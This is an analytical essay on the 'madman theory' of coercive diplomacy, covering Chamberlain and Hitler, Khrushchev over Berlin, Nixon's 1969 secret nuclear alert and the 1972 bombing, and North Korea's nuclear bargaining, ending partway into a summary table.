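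Whether to concede therefore depended heavily on what Hitler would do next. He told Chamberlain that the Sudetenland was his last territorial ambition in Europe and that he didn't want people of other races in the Reich. Chamberlain had told his cabinet in March that seizing all of Czechoslovakia would not fit Hitler's policy of uniting Germans, and in late September he told his closest colleagues that he believed Hitler. Alexander Cadogan of the Foreign Office argued against war on the same grounds, and Britain and France gave way.

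McManus acknowledges that Chamberlain may have exaggerated his trust in Hitler to get the Munich agreement approved, but she replies that he would not have needed to unless his colleagues cared whether Hitler's aims were limited. This is a fair reply, and the records of what British officials told one another make the Sudetenland her best case. Hitler's professed principle also mattered, because it gave his demands a natural stopping point. He went past that point in March 1939, when German troops occupied Prague. Britain then gave Poland a guarantee and declared war when he invaded that September.

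The British may also have been wrong about how little Hitler minded war in 1938. According to *Modeling threats and promises* (2023), a game-theoretic study of the crisis, Hitler dropped his planned invasion of the Sudetenland at the last minute because he came to believe that the British, French and Czechs would resist, and he preferred to avoid an all-out war. McManus's argument can still hold, because it concerns what Hitler's opponents believed. But if the study is right, Chamberlain made concessions because he mistakenly thought Hitler was indifferent to war.

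In November 1958, Khrushchev threatened to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end American, British and French military access to West Berlin within six months. Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, called him "a madman like Hitler capable of anything", but most Western officials did not think he was mad. Patrick Reilly, the British ambassador in Moscow, had assured his prime minister that summer that Khrushchev was a normal human being with a normal family life. He added that Khrushchev had lost a son in the Second World War, implying that he understood the suffering war causes.

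Western officials mainly feared Khrushchev's temper. In 1956 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, told the National Security Council that earlier Soviet leaders had been chess players, but that Khrushchev was often drunk and could act without calculating the consequences. After British officials visited Moscow in early 1959, Reilly thought it would be hard to be firm over Berlin without setting off a "wild emotional reaction". The British were willing to recognize East Germany and negotiate new arrangements for access to Berlin.

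American officials were less impressed. A State Department report of March 1959 argued that Khrushchev's mood swings were strategic, and Nixon, then vice president, came back from Moscow that July convinced that Khrushchev's volatility was an act. But they did not dismiss the danger. Pentagon officials had thought Soviet military action likely when the crisis began, and even President Eisenhower took part in planning for a war. He regretted that the United States had committed itself so firmly to West Berlin, but he thought backing down would gravely damage the country's reputation. Khrushchev withdrew the ultimatum in September 1959 without getting the Western powers out of West Berlin.

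L was very large for Eisenhower, so a modest chance of an angry war was not enough to make him concede. The British put L lower or p higher, or both. McManus takes their willingness to concede as a sign that a reputation for temper can work against a less determined opponent. That is reasonable, but the prediction that such a reputation is "potentially helpful" would have fitted either outcome. Khrushchev's assurance was also in some doubt, because Dulles worried that if Khrushchev got his way on Berlin, the excitement might lead him to start trouble elsewhere.

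### Saddam Hussein and Qaddafi

In a psychological profile from November 2002, British intelligence analysts called Saddam Hussein a "judicious political calculator", though one with a taste for risk and a distorted view of costs and benefits. They thought he wanted to be remembered alongside Nebuchadnezzar and Saladin, who had both taken Jerusalem. A State Department memorandum from August 2002 warned that he might prefer to go down fighting for his place in history. President George W. Bush called him a madman and doubted that anyone could keep him "in a box".

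McManus argues that this view of Saddam made war more attractive to the Bush administration. A man with boundless ambitions would presumably want weapons of mass destruction, and the threat of retaliation might not stop him from using them. If a conflict was coming anyway, it was better to fight before he was ready. Saddam's decision to readmit weapons inspectors in late 2002 did not prevent the invasion.

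Bill Clinton's administration had reached a different conclusion about Saddam. Intelligence assessments at the time held that he cared most about the survival of his regime and that others had deterred him before, and officials thought they could contain him without an invasion. This comparison is useful because it holds the leader constant, but much else had changed, above all because of the attacks of September 11, 2001. McManus herself doesn't regard Saddam's reputation as the sole cause of the war. She also lists the Bush administration's interventionist ideology.

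Saddam had reason to doubt American assurances as well. Cebul and colleagues quote his minister Tariq Aziz, who complained to UN inspectors after the first Gulf War that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack even if it complied. They also cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who observed in 2003 that the Bush administration would not promise to leave Saddam in power if he gave up his weapons.

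Ronald Reagan's officials thought Muammar al-Qaddafi, the ruler of Libya, was barely capable of calculation. Reagan called him "flaky" and an unpredictable fanatic. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, repeated a rumor that an incurable venereal disease gave him bouts of madness. The CIA judged him "not controllable", and according to a press leak it believed he took hallucinogenic drugs.

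Qaddafi had sponsored terrorism and claimed the Gulf of Sidra as Libyan waters. The Reagan administration sent naval patrols into the gulf, approved covert operations to remove him, and launched airstrikes on Libya in April 1986, after the bombing of a Berlin disco. Reagan himself chose one of the targets, a barracks that contained both a terrorism command center and Qaddafi's home. The White House had a statement ready in case Qaddafi died that called his death a "fortunate by-product" of self-defense.

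Reagan said publicly that the strikes would give Qaddafi "incentives and reasons to alter his criminal behavior". Giving him incentives would have been pointless if Reagan really thought that Qaddafi couldn't respond to them. McManus doubts that Reagan meant what he said, because she found no sign in senior officials' memoirs that they had seriously discussed how Qaddafi would react. The officials justified the strikes mainly by the need to protect America's reputation with other adversaries.

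Qaddafi survived and later bargained successfully with the United States. Cebul and colleagues note that in 2003, before dismantling his nuclear program, he repeatedly sought and got assurances that Washington would not press for regime change. A leader with a strong reputation for madness can therefore still make a deal, at least when seventeen years have passed and he is the one giving something up. In 2011 the United States joined the military intervention that led to his removal and death.

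### How much four cases can prove

McManus presents her cases as a plausibility test, not as proof. They are good evidence that officials distinguish between kinds of madness and worry about what a leader will do after they concede. Chamberlain's discussions with his cabinet are hard to explain otherwise. But she had few well-documented crises to choose from, and she chose leaders whose fates she already knew. With one case for each type, any other difference between the leaders could account for the results.

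Military power is the most troublesome difference between the cases. Hitler and Khrushchev could do terrible damage to their opponents, whereas Saddam and Qaddafi could not do much to the United States. McManus answers that the Bush administration attacked Saddam partly to stop him from becoming stronger, so somewhat more power might not have protected him. She also thinks the United States would have tolerated more from Saddam and Qaddafi if it had not seen each provocation as part of a pattern. We still can't tell from either answer how the United States would have treated Saddam if he had already had a large nuclear arsenal.

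Saddam and Qaddafi also had a different aim from Hitler and Khrushchev, who demanded a change and threatened war if they didn't get it. Saddam expelled inspectors and Qaddafi sponsored attacks, and each then tried to deter the American response. Their cases show how a reputation for madness can invite an attack, but they are weak evidence about whether it wins concessions. For both men, McManus also relies heavily on the memoirs of American officials, who had a war or an airstrike to justify and good reason to describe the enemy as impossible to bargain with.

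All four leaders were dictators, so the cases don't show whether an elected leader can acquire such a reputation. A larger sample could address some of these problems. McManus (2019) assembled one from news reports about leaders for *Crazy Like a Fox?*, a statistical study that shares its main title with her talk.

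## Nixon's attempt in Vietnam

Richard Nixon tried to make his enemies think he might be mad, and his aides recorded much of what they did to create that impression. He was an elected president, unlike the leaders in McManus's four cases. When he took office in January 1969, more than half a million American troops were in Vietnam and the peace talks in Paris had stalled. He wanted North Vietnam to pull its troops out of the South when the Americans left. For a show of madness to achieve this, his opponents had to notice it, connect it with Vietnam, and believe that he might do something extreme.

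Nixon thought he had seen a nuclear threat work when he was vice president under Dwight Eisenhower, who believed that he had ended the Korean War in 1953 by warning China that he would use nuclear weapons. When Eisenhower told President Johnson this in 1965, State Department officials searched the files for the warning and found only vaguer signals, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2023), a research group in Washington. For example, John Foster Dulles had told India's prime minister that the United States would probably make a "stronger, rather than lesser" military effort if the armistice talks failed, and he had assumed that the Chinese would hear of it. The historians Jeffrey Kimball and William Burr, who wrote a book about Nixon's threats, conclude that no evidence supports Eisenhower's claim.

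### Warnings to Moscow and Hanoi

A week after his inauguration, Nixon had lunch at the Pentagon with Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, and General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They discussed military moves that might "jar the North Vietnamese" into concessions. Staff officers then drew up a list of operations the United States could carry out or fake. The most alarming was a "technical escalation", in which experts on chemical, biological and radiological weapons would visit the Far East while diplomats hinted that the war might change. Laird passed the list on but told Kissinger that he was more impressed by its disadvantages than by its chances of success. Kissinger asked for something with a "lower profile", according to *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002).

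In March, White House staff put the madman strategy in writing, saying the Soviets should worry that "we are losing our patience and may get out of control". Nixon aimed the threat at Moscow because he thought it could make Hanoi settle. He told the French president, Charles de Gaulle, that the Soviets supplied 85 percent of North Vietnam's weapons. But going through Moscow gave the plan more ways to fail. The Soviets had to become worried, they had to press Hanoi, and Hanoi had to give way. If each step had even odds, the plan had a one in eight chance of working.

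Nixon also tried to frighten Hanoi directly. In April he approved a naval ruse to create a "state of indecision" among North Vietnam's leaders about whether he would mine their ports. Carrier aircraft practiced laying mines in Subic Bay in the Philippines, and the Navy shipped 1,000 mines there. Hanoi made no concessions, but in August two investigators working for the US Senate came across the mines and worried that Nixon was about to escalate the war. Naval officers assured them that the exercise was routine.

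The warnings became more specific over the summer. On 15 July Nixon asked Jean Sainteny, a French intermediary, to tell Hanoi that he hoped for a settlement by 1 November. Without one, he would "regretfully find himself obliged" to take "measures of great consequence and force". On 3 August he told the Romanian leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had his own contacts in Hanoi, that he didn't make idle threats. On 27 September he phoned Kissinger, by arrangement, during Kissinger's meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Nixon wanted Dobrynin to know that the train had left the station and was heading down the tracks.

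The remark about the train suggests a man losing control of events, but the message to Hanoi is an ordinary ultimatum from a man who says he would rather not act on it. In May, Kissinger had told Dobrynin that Nixon would accept any political system in South Vietnam as long as there was "a fairly reasonable interval" between the agreement and the change. This assurance was useful because it made clear that Nixon's demands would stop, but it fit poorly with the idea that he cared enough about South Vietnam to risk a nuclear war over it. In June Nixon announced that he would start bringing American troops home, which was good evidence that he wanted to get out.

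### Duck Hook

In July 1969 Navy officers drafted a plan, code-named Duck Hook, to mine the harbor at Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port. The 50-page plan had versions for one, two or three aircraft carriers. Over the next few months Kissinger and his aides decided that mining would not be enough and added bombing of urban and industrial targets. They meant to begin in early November, just after Nixon's deadline.

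In mid-September the planners also wrote down two nuclear options. One was to close three mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos with "clean" nuclear weapons, which probably meant small airbursts with little fallout. The other was to cut the two railroads between North Vietnam and China with nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive thinks this may have been the only time Nixon's White House planners put nuclear options on paper. Anthony Lake, an aide to Kissinger, asked what the United States would do next after setting such a precedent, and what it would do if the attacks failed.

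In July a CIA informant reported that the South Vietnamese president, Nguyen Van Thieu, had told political associates that somebody was advising Nixon to drop a nuclear bomb on the North. Kimball and Burr don't know where Thieu heard this. They think Nixon may have told him when the two men met on Midway Island in June, perhaps to reassure him after the news that American troops would be leaving.

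Nixon had two main reasons to hesitate over Duck Hook. Opponents of the war had called large demonstrations for 15 October and mid-November, and he feared that an attack between the two would produce "horrible results" at home. Laird had also written a severe critique of a similar plan that the Joint Chiefs were preparing. He cited a CIA analysis that a blockade would disrupt North Vietnam's supplies only temporarily, and he warned that the United States might lose more than 100 bombers within five days. Laird also expected a "devastating" public reaction if American casualties grew.

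On 29 September Nixon asked Kissinger whether they could attack before the first demonstration. Kissinger said yes, but warned that this would confuse the North Vietnamese and "look as if we tricked them", because Nixon had given them until 1 November. Kissinger was right to worry, since if Nixon had ignored this deadline, Hanoi would have had no reason to trust the next one. But he was trying to protect Nixon's reputation for keeping his word, and a president who was really getting out of control would be unlikely to consider that.

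In October Nixon called off the attack. A PBS documentary, *The Movement and the "Madman"*, credits the demonstrators with making him do so. The National Security Archive's account also gives some weight to Laird's objections, and the two influences are hard to separate because Laird was himself worried about public opinion. Hanoi could see the problem without reading Laird's memorandum, because the protests were on American television and suggested that Nixon would suffer serious political damage if he did what he threatened. With his deadline a few weeks away and no attack to follow it, Nixon ordered a nuclear alert instead.

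### The secret alert of October 1969

Nixon gave the order in early October, and Kissinger and his military assistant, Alexander Haig, passed it to the Pentagon. Wheeler learned on 9 October that Kissinger wanted a plan to convince the Soviet Union that the United States was "getting ready for any eventuality on or about 1 November 1969". The next day Wheeler cabled the commanders of American forces around the world. He told them only that "higher authority" wanted to test their readiness for a possible confrontation with the Soviet Union.

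The order to Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, took effect at 8 a.m. on 13 October. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969) told the command to stop all training flights and put as many bombers as possible back on ground alert. Grounding the bombers made more of them available for a real mission, and Soviet intelligence was likely to notice that they had stopped flying. The missiles were always on high alert, so they were hard to use as a signal. Wheeler did not change the level on DEFCON, the scale of military readiness that the Pentagon devised in 1959 (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*). Raising it would have been a much clearer signal.

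On 15 October, Wheeler (1969) proposed further actions to intensify the signals to the Soviets until the end of the month, in a *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*. The White House approved them on 17 October. Ships maneuvered in the Atlantic, the Mediterranean, the Gulf of Aden and the Sea of Japan, and the Navy sent as many missile submarines to sea as it could. The bombers resumed flying on 18 October. Two days later, the American destroyer *Orleck* intercepted the Soviet freighter *Svirsk* on its way to Haiphong and followed it, while a small drone helicopter filmed the freighter's crew.

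Strategic Air Command grounded its aircraft again on 25 October, except for those in Giant Lance, an operation in which B-52 bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew circuits over eastern Alaska. Their orders set the start for late on 26 October, and the command's own history dates the flights from 27 to 30 October. On 28 October the Joint Chiefs ordered every command to return its units to normal early on 30 October, two days before Nixon's ultimatum expired. Anyone in Moscow who had connected the alert with the deadline would have seen the Americans stand down before it arrived.

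Kissinger doubted the operation would work. On 20 October he told Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, that it had produced "little twitches" and had a 30 percent chance of success. Less than an hour and a half later he told his old mentor Fritz Kraemer that "something we are doing" had a 10 percent chance and "no business succeeding", according to the State Department's notes to Wheeler's memorandum.

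The commanders who carried out the alert did not know its purpose. Officers at Strategic Air Command guessed that it was related to Vietnam. Wheeler himself complained to Laird on 6 November that he could hardly measure the operation's success when "the objectives of the test are unknown". The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* quotes his suggestion that next time somebody should tell at least the two of them and the senior commanders the purpose. The public learned of the alert only in the early 1980s, from a book by the journalist Seymour Hersh.

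### The danger of an accident

The Air Force had good reason to be nervous about flying with nuclear weapons. In January 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the Air Force then ended its routine airborne patrols with such weapons. Giant Lance revived the practice to send a signal that might go unnoticed.

The alert also coincided with High Heels, an annual exercise in which officials rehearsed a nuclear war. Behr (1969), in *JCS Exercise*, a memorandum to Kissinger, described it as a test of the procedures for rising world tension, general war and the operations that would follow. Participants would therefore be sending one another mock orders to use nuclear weapons while real bombers were on alert. An official at the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that if the Soviets intercepted such a message and also saw the bombers stand down and the radios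 go silent, they might connect them, which "could cause a hazardous situation". Radio traffic from the exercise could also delay urgent reports on Soviet reactions.

The official's memorandum, which the National Security Archive has released, recommended canceling High Heels, partly because the exercise would make it extremely difficult to tell whether the Soviets had noticed the alert. Laird wanted to postpone the alert instead, but Kissinger refused. They finally cut High Heels back to officials in the Washington area.

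The planners decided against extra reconnaissance flights along the Soviet border because a flight might lead to an incident, but they could not supervise everything that so many commands did. According to *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, officers fought some of the president's orders, obeyed others only in part, and carried out still others more vigorously, in ways that suited their own organizations. Generals who don't know the purpose of an alert will have trouble judging which risks are worth taking for it.

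Sagan and Suri (2003) conclude in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that the operation was dangerous as well as ineffective, and "produced the worst of all worlds". The size of the risk is hard to judge because no accident happened. Their conclusion is still fair, because an alert that achieved nothing was not worth even a small chance of losing a bomber or provoking the Soviets.

### What Moscow noticed

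American intelligence agencies watched for a reaction throughout the alert. On 27 October, the CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969) reviewed unusual moves by Soviet and Chinese forces. Most had a better explanation than the American alert. Soviet activity in the Sea of Japan had increased after an American task force began operating there. China had gone on alert, but its border talks with the Soviet Union were about to open. The CIA found only one activity that seemed clearly related to the American alert, and censors have blacked out what it was. Even this might have been a response to High Heels, another exercise in the Aegean or tensions in the Middle East.

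The Joint Chiefs were more hopeful. On 21 October two Soviet missile ships in the Red Sea turned around and headed toward the Gulf of Aden, where three American ships were assembling. Wheeler told Laird that the Soviets had noticed the American ships, and the Joint Chiefs recommended keeping the American ships there. But the president of nearby Somalia had been assassinated on 15 October, and a coup followed on the day the Soviet ships turned. The CIA thought the Soviets were reacting at least partly to the American ships, but as part of a local crisis and not because they had detected a worldwide alert.

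The CIA saw no sign of "acute concern" in Moscow. There was no general alert in the Soviet Union, and Soviet newspapers and diplomats did not mention the American alert. Kissinger had hoped that Dobrynin's mid-October request to see Nixon might be a "big break" on Vietnam, but neither Soviet policy nor Hanoi's position in Paris changed. The National Security Archive has found no evidence in Soviet sources, including the memoirs of Dobrynin and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, that any Soviets knew of the alert. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* suggested that the Soviets may not have noticed, may not have cared, or may have had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon believed. Soviet military archives might one day show which explanation is right.

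Even if the Soviets had noticed everything, they would have had little reason to think Nixon was mad. His commanders had instructions to make their actions "discernible" but not threatening, and a careful government that wanted to test its forces or show firmness would have done much the same. Nixon could have sent a more convincing signal by raising the DEFCON level or announcing the alert, but that would have alarmed the American public and his allies and increased the risk of a Soviet response he couldn't control.

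### Vietnam or China

The alert's purpose is disputed. Burr and Kimball, like Sagan and Suri, argue that Nixon wanted to worry the Soviets into pressuring Hanoi. The other explanation is that he wanted to deter the Soviet Union from attacking China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over Zhenbao Island that March. CNA, an American research organization, reports that Moscow then hinted several times that it might use nuclear weapons, especially against China's nuclear facilities. On 27 August, CIA director Richard Helms told reporters that the Soviets had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China.

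State Department historians had access to the classified files, but wrote in their published volume of documents that the record "offers no definitive explanation" of why American forces went on alert. They noted that Kissinger did not mention the alert in his memoirs, except perhaps in a remark that the United States "raised our profile somewhat" to show it was not indifferent to Soviet threats against Chinese facilities. The State Department's *Sources*, a guide to the files behind the volume, calls the alert "a special documentary challenge".

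The evidence for Vietnam is nevertheless stronger, because much of it dates from the time. Haldeman wrote in his diary on 17 October that Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity" under way to jar the Soviets and North Vietnam. Kissinger's plan for Duck Hook that summer had already included a higher state of alert for the bombers and the Pacific forces. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces questions that Laird's staff prepared for a meeting on 20 October, including whether Soviet or North Vietnamese sources were picking up the tests. The 1 November date matched Nixon's ultimatum to Hanoi and had no obvious connection with China, and following a freighter to Haiphong would not have done much to protect Beijing. Nixon may have had China in mind as well, since the same alert could serve both purposes.

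This uncertainty was a serious weakness in the signal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs did not know what the alert was for, and historians with access to the files still can't be sure. Soviet analysts, who could see only ships and aircraft, would have had to work out that the Americans wanted them to do something, that it concerned Vietnam, and that the alternative was an attack by a president who had lost his self-control. Their best clue was Nixon's phone call about the train, which came two weeks before the alert began.

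### Kissinger's explanation in 1972

The record of a 1972 conversation between Kissinger and Gardner Tucker, a Pentagon official, is better evidence for the madman strategy than Haldeman's memoir. Kissinger said the president's strategy in Vietnam and in a Middle East crisis had been to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think "we might be 'crazy'" and might go much further.

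In a conversation about nuclear war plans, Kissinger told Tucker that no president would want to use any of the options in the existing plan. The Pentagon was looking for smaller options that would make a more believable threat. Kissinger had spent three years helping Nixon seem capable of anything, but he evidently did not think this had made an all-out nuclear threat credible. The record is good evidence of what Nixon was trying to do, but it contains nothing about whether the other side ever thought he was crazy.

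### The December 1972 bombing and the Paris accord

Nixon's admirers have a better case for 1972 than for 1969. North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery that spring. In May Nixon mined Haiphong harbor and resumed heavy bombing of the North, steps he had only pretended to prepare for in 1969. In October Hanoi's negotiator, Le Duc Tho, dropped the demand that Thieu's government be replaced by a coalition, and he and Kissinger soon had a draft agreement.

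Thieu rejected it, mainly because it let North Vietnamese troops stay in the South. Kissinger took dozens of Thieu's proposed changes back to Paris in November. Hanoi resisted most of them and raised objections of its own, and the talks broke down in mid-December. From 18 to 29 December, American aircraft, including large numbers of B-52s, bombed the Hanoi and Haiphong areas. North Vietnam reported more than 1,600 civilians killed, and the United States lost 15 B-52s. The negotiators met again on 8 January, and the parties signed an agreement on 27 January 1973. To many people, this sequence suggested that the bombing had forced Hanoi to accept terms better for the United States.

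The two texts don't support this. The October draft provided for a ceasefire in place, with American forces withdrawn and prisoners returned within 60 days. Thieu would stay in office, and a council that included the Communists would help organize elections. The January accord kept all of these terms and still did not require North Vietnamese troops to leave the South. John Negroponte, an aide to Kissinger, is said to have joked that the United States had bombed the North Vietnamese into accepting American concessions. The accord did improve some terms for Thieu. It required both sides to respect the demilitarized zone between North and South, described the international monitoring in more detail, and no longer called the council an "administrative structure", which Thieu had read as a disguised coalition government. But these changes were minor, and the negotiators had discussed them before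 the bombing began.

The bombing may still have brought Hanoi back to the table sooner. Nixon suspected that the North Vietnamese were stalling until the new Congress met in January and cut off money for the war. But Hanoi had been ready to sign in October, and Thieu had refused. The bombing gave Thieu some reason to believe Nixon's private promises to retaliate if Hanoi broke the agreement. Nixon also told him the United States would sign without him if necessary. In January Thieu accepted much the same terms he had turned down in October, so Nixon's threats and promises to him may have mattered more than the bombing's effect on Hanoi.

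It's also doubtful how much Nixon's apparent madness had to do with Hanoi's return to the talks. The December bombing was ordinary compellence. Hanoi did not have to guess whether Nixon would attack, because the attack was already under way. His critics did call it irrational, and North Vietnam's leaders may have wondered what he would do next, but they could have returned simply to stop the damage.

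### The case for Nixon

James Boys, a historian of American foreign policy, is more sympathetic to the strategy. His book argues that calculated irrationality can terrify adversaries into submission, "but at enormous risk", according to *US Grand Strategy and the Madman Theory* (2026), the Center for the National Interest's notice of a talk he gave that May. The publisher's description of the book, *US grand strategy and the Madman Theory*, contrasts Nixon, who kept his version "tightly controlled and behind the scenes", with Donald Trump, who made a public spectacle of his. It also suggests that madness, real or performed, can be "a feature, not a bug" in American diplomacy.

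Keeping the threat secret had some advantages, since a government can give in to a secret threat, and a president can drop one, without public humiliation. When Nixon's deadline passed on 1 November 1969, most Americans didn't know he had set one, and on 3 November he went on television to ask them to support a gradual withdrawal. But Hanoi knew about the deadline and knew that no measures of great consequence had followed, which can only have made his next warning less believable. The alert was also not controlled as tightly as it was kept secret, if Sagan and Suri are right about how the commanders treated their orders.

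The best evidence that pressure worked is Hanoi's concession on Thieu's government in October 1972, when the Communists settled for less than the coalition they had insisted on in 1969. But by then they had lost a great many men in the spring offensive, and Nixon had made a larger concession. He had given up on getting North Vietnamese troops out of the South, which was the aim of his threats in 1969.

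Nixon and Kissinger had also stopped expecting South Vietnam to last. In August 1972 Kissinger told Nixon that they needed a formula to hold things together for "a year or two", after which nobody would care. On 23 October, when they had a draft agreement, Nixon told Haig that South Vietnam had to survive for a reasonable time but "doesn't have to survive forever". Kissinger admitted in July 1974 that he had thought the agreement "might be a two-year thing". North Vietnamese troops took Saigon in April 1975, two years and three months after the signing.

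## North Korea's use of brinkmanship

On 15 April 1969, three months after Nixon took office, North Korean fighters shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance plane and killed all 31 men on board. A month earlier, Nixon's staff had written that the Soviets should worry he might get out of control. Nixon sent warships to the area but did not retaliate. Two years later Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, told Romania's Ceaușescu that the Americans "don't want to continue this fight". Even if Nixon had a reputation for madness elsewhere, North Korea's leader evidently did not share that view.

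North Korea itself looks like better evidence for the madman theory. It is small and poor, yet it has provoked the United States for sixty years, survived, and sometimes received fuel or food afterwards. *International Relations Theory and the Second Korean War* (2003) quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who wrote in 1994 that North Korea had shown "more consistently reckless provocations than any other government". If foreign governments gave this aid because they thought its leaders were mad, North Korea would be the theory's best example. Whether it is depends on how much they gave and what they feared.

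### 1993–94: a freeze in exchange for reactors

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, promising not to make nuclear weapons. By early 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency suspected that North Korea had separated more plutonium at its Yongbyon complex than it admitted, and inspectors asked to see two sites that might hold the waste. On 12 March North Korea gave the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal. It wanted direct talks with the United States, an end to the large annual military exercises by American and South Korean forces, and a promise that the United States would not attack. It suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, a day before the notice ran out, after American negotiators agreed to continue talks and offered assurances against the use of force.

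Hughes (1996), in *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis and Japanese Security*, describes North Korea's refusal of inspections in these years as a deliberate policy to deepen foreign fears about its nuclear program. North Korea's language also became more alarming. In March 1994 a North Korean negotiator told his South Korean counterpart that Seoul was not far away and would become a "sea of fire" if war broke out. This is still North Korea's best-known threat, but it was mainly a way to deter an attack, since it concerned what would happen in a war.

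The pressure on Washington to make concessions came from the Yongbyon reactor, where technicians began unloading fuel rods in May 1994. The rods held enough plutonium for about five bombs. North Korea could easily keep up this kind of compellence, because each week brought it closer to having the bombs and the pressure didn't depend on anyone believing that Kim Il Sung would do something crazy.

President Clinton said in November 1993 that North Korea "cannot be allowed to develop a nuclear bomb". In June 1994 his administration sought UN sanctions, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. The Pentagon studied an air strike on Yongbyon and prepared to send more troops to South Korea. Then former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, where Kim Il Sung offered to freeze the program if talks resumed. Kim died in July and his son, Kim Jong Il, took over.

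In October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze its known nuclear program. In return, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Enigma of The North*, it would get security assurances, 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year, and two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bombs. The analyst Michael Mazarr, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *North Korea's Nuclear 'Threat'*, thought Clinton had retreated because the costs of strict enforcement, including the risk of a war in Korea, were "simply too high."

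Most of the fuel oil arrived, though often late, with more than 3 million tons delivered by the end of 2002. Builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002, when the target for finishing the project was 2003. Relations had soured years earlier. In August 1998, North Korea fired a three-stage missile over Japan, and *The New York Times* reported on a suspected secret bomb-making site under a mountain. *Mistrust and the Korean Peninsula*, from the government-funded United States Institute of Peace, warned that the peninsula was "on the brink of crisis once again". American inspectors who visited the suspected site in 1999 found empty tunnels.

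### 2002–07: a bomb test and the six-party deals

In October 2002, American envoys told North Korea they knew it was secretly working on uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. The United States stopped its fuel oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor, and in January 2003 announced that it was leaving the treaty after all. *North Korea's "Second Nuclear Diplomacy"* (2004), from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes this as a repeat of 1993–94, with North Korea again using its nuclear program as a bargaining chip. North Korea demanded that the United States give up its "hostile policy" and said it would otherwise have to arm itself.

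China brought the United States and North Korea together with South Korea, Japan and Russia in the six-party talks. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and programs, and the United States said it had no intention of attacking. That same month the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering money for North Korea, and the bank's North Korean accounts, worth about $25 million, were frozen. North Korea boycotted the talks, then tested missiles in July 2006 and its first nuclear bomb on 9 October.

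The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week, but four months later North Korea had a deal. It would get 50,000 tons of fuel oil for shutting down Yongbyon and the equivalent of another 950,000 tons for disabling the plant and declaring all its nuclear programs. The United States also arranged the return of the $25 million. North Korea shut the reactor in July 2007 and blew up its cooling tower the next summer, and Washington took it off the list of state sponsors of terrorism in October 2008. The talks broke down that December over how inspectors would check the declaration. By then North Korea had received most of the fuel and aid. In the spring of 2009 it expelled the inspectors again and tested a second bomb.

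This is the episode in which a provocation most plausibly won a concession. The Bush administration refused to give way over the Macau accounts until after the test. But the test came a month before Bush's party lost control of Congress, in a year when the war in Iraq was going badly, so he had other reasons to want a diplomatic success. The rest of the 2007 deal mostly put into practice what the six governments had agreed in 2005. The test also frightened people by showing that North Korea could build a bomb, and that would have frightened them whatever they thought of its leader.

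### 2017–19: two leaders threatening each other

Kim Jong Un, who succeeded his father in 2011, tested missiles in July 2017 that could probably reach the American mainland. Donald Trump wanted him to give up his nuclear weapons unilaterally. In August Trump threatened "fire and fury like the world has never seen", and in September he told the UN that he might have to "totally destroy North Korea". He also called Kim a madman, and Kim called him deranged. Earlier that year, after other American threats, Federal News Network had suggested that the two countries might have swapped their usual roles, with Washington now rushing to the brink and backing away.

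North Korea continued its threats and weapons tests after the "fire and fury" remark. The next day, it said it was considering a plan to fire missiles into the sea near Guam, an American island with large military bases. On 3 September it tested its most powerful bomb so far, and in late November it tested a bigger missile and declared its nuclear force complete. In December its foreign ministry called war with the Trump administration an "established fact" and said the only remaining question was when it would start.

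Both leaders then turned to diplomacy. Kim announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests in April 2018, and he met Trump in Singapore on 12 June. Their joint statement promised new relations, a lasting peace, work toward "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", and the return of the remains of American soldiers. Trump suspended large exercises with South Korea. At the second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon if the UN lifted the most damaging sanctions. Trump wanted much more, and the meeting ended early. The two met briefly at the border in June but reached no agreement.

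In October 2026, a White House official still claimed that these summits had "stabilized the Korean Peninsula". The order of events gives the claim some support, since a pause in testing followed the threats. Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, are not persuaded. They point out that North Korea may have had no need for more tests, which fits Kim's announcement that his arsenal was complete. South Korean diplomats arranged the Singapore meeting, and the UN had banned most of North Korea's exports during 2017. Kim said at the end of 2019 that the pause no longer bound him, and he resumed long-range missile tests in 2022.

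Seitz and Talmadge also explain why Trump's threats did not get him more. Kim could hardly tell what Trump would accept as denuclearization. He also had reason to doubt that Trump would start a war over missile tests that had been going on for years, especially when the secretary of defense, James Mattis, was saying in Seoul that the American goal "is not war". And if Kim disarmed, he would face the next demand from a weaker position. Seitz and Talmadge admit that they can't prove Kim feared this, but he had recent examples. Qaddafi was killed eight years after giving up his nuclear program, and a month before the Singapore summit Trump had withdrawn from a nuclear agreement that Iran was complying with.

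### What North Korea received

| | Promised to North Korea | What it received | What it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed Framework, 1994** | Two reactors, 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year, security assurances, better relations | Fuel oil until late 2002; foundations for the reactors | An eight-year freeze at Yongbyon |
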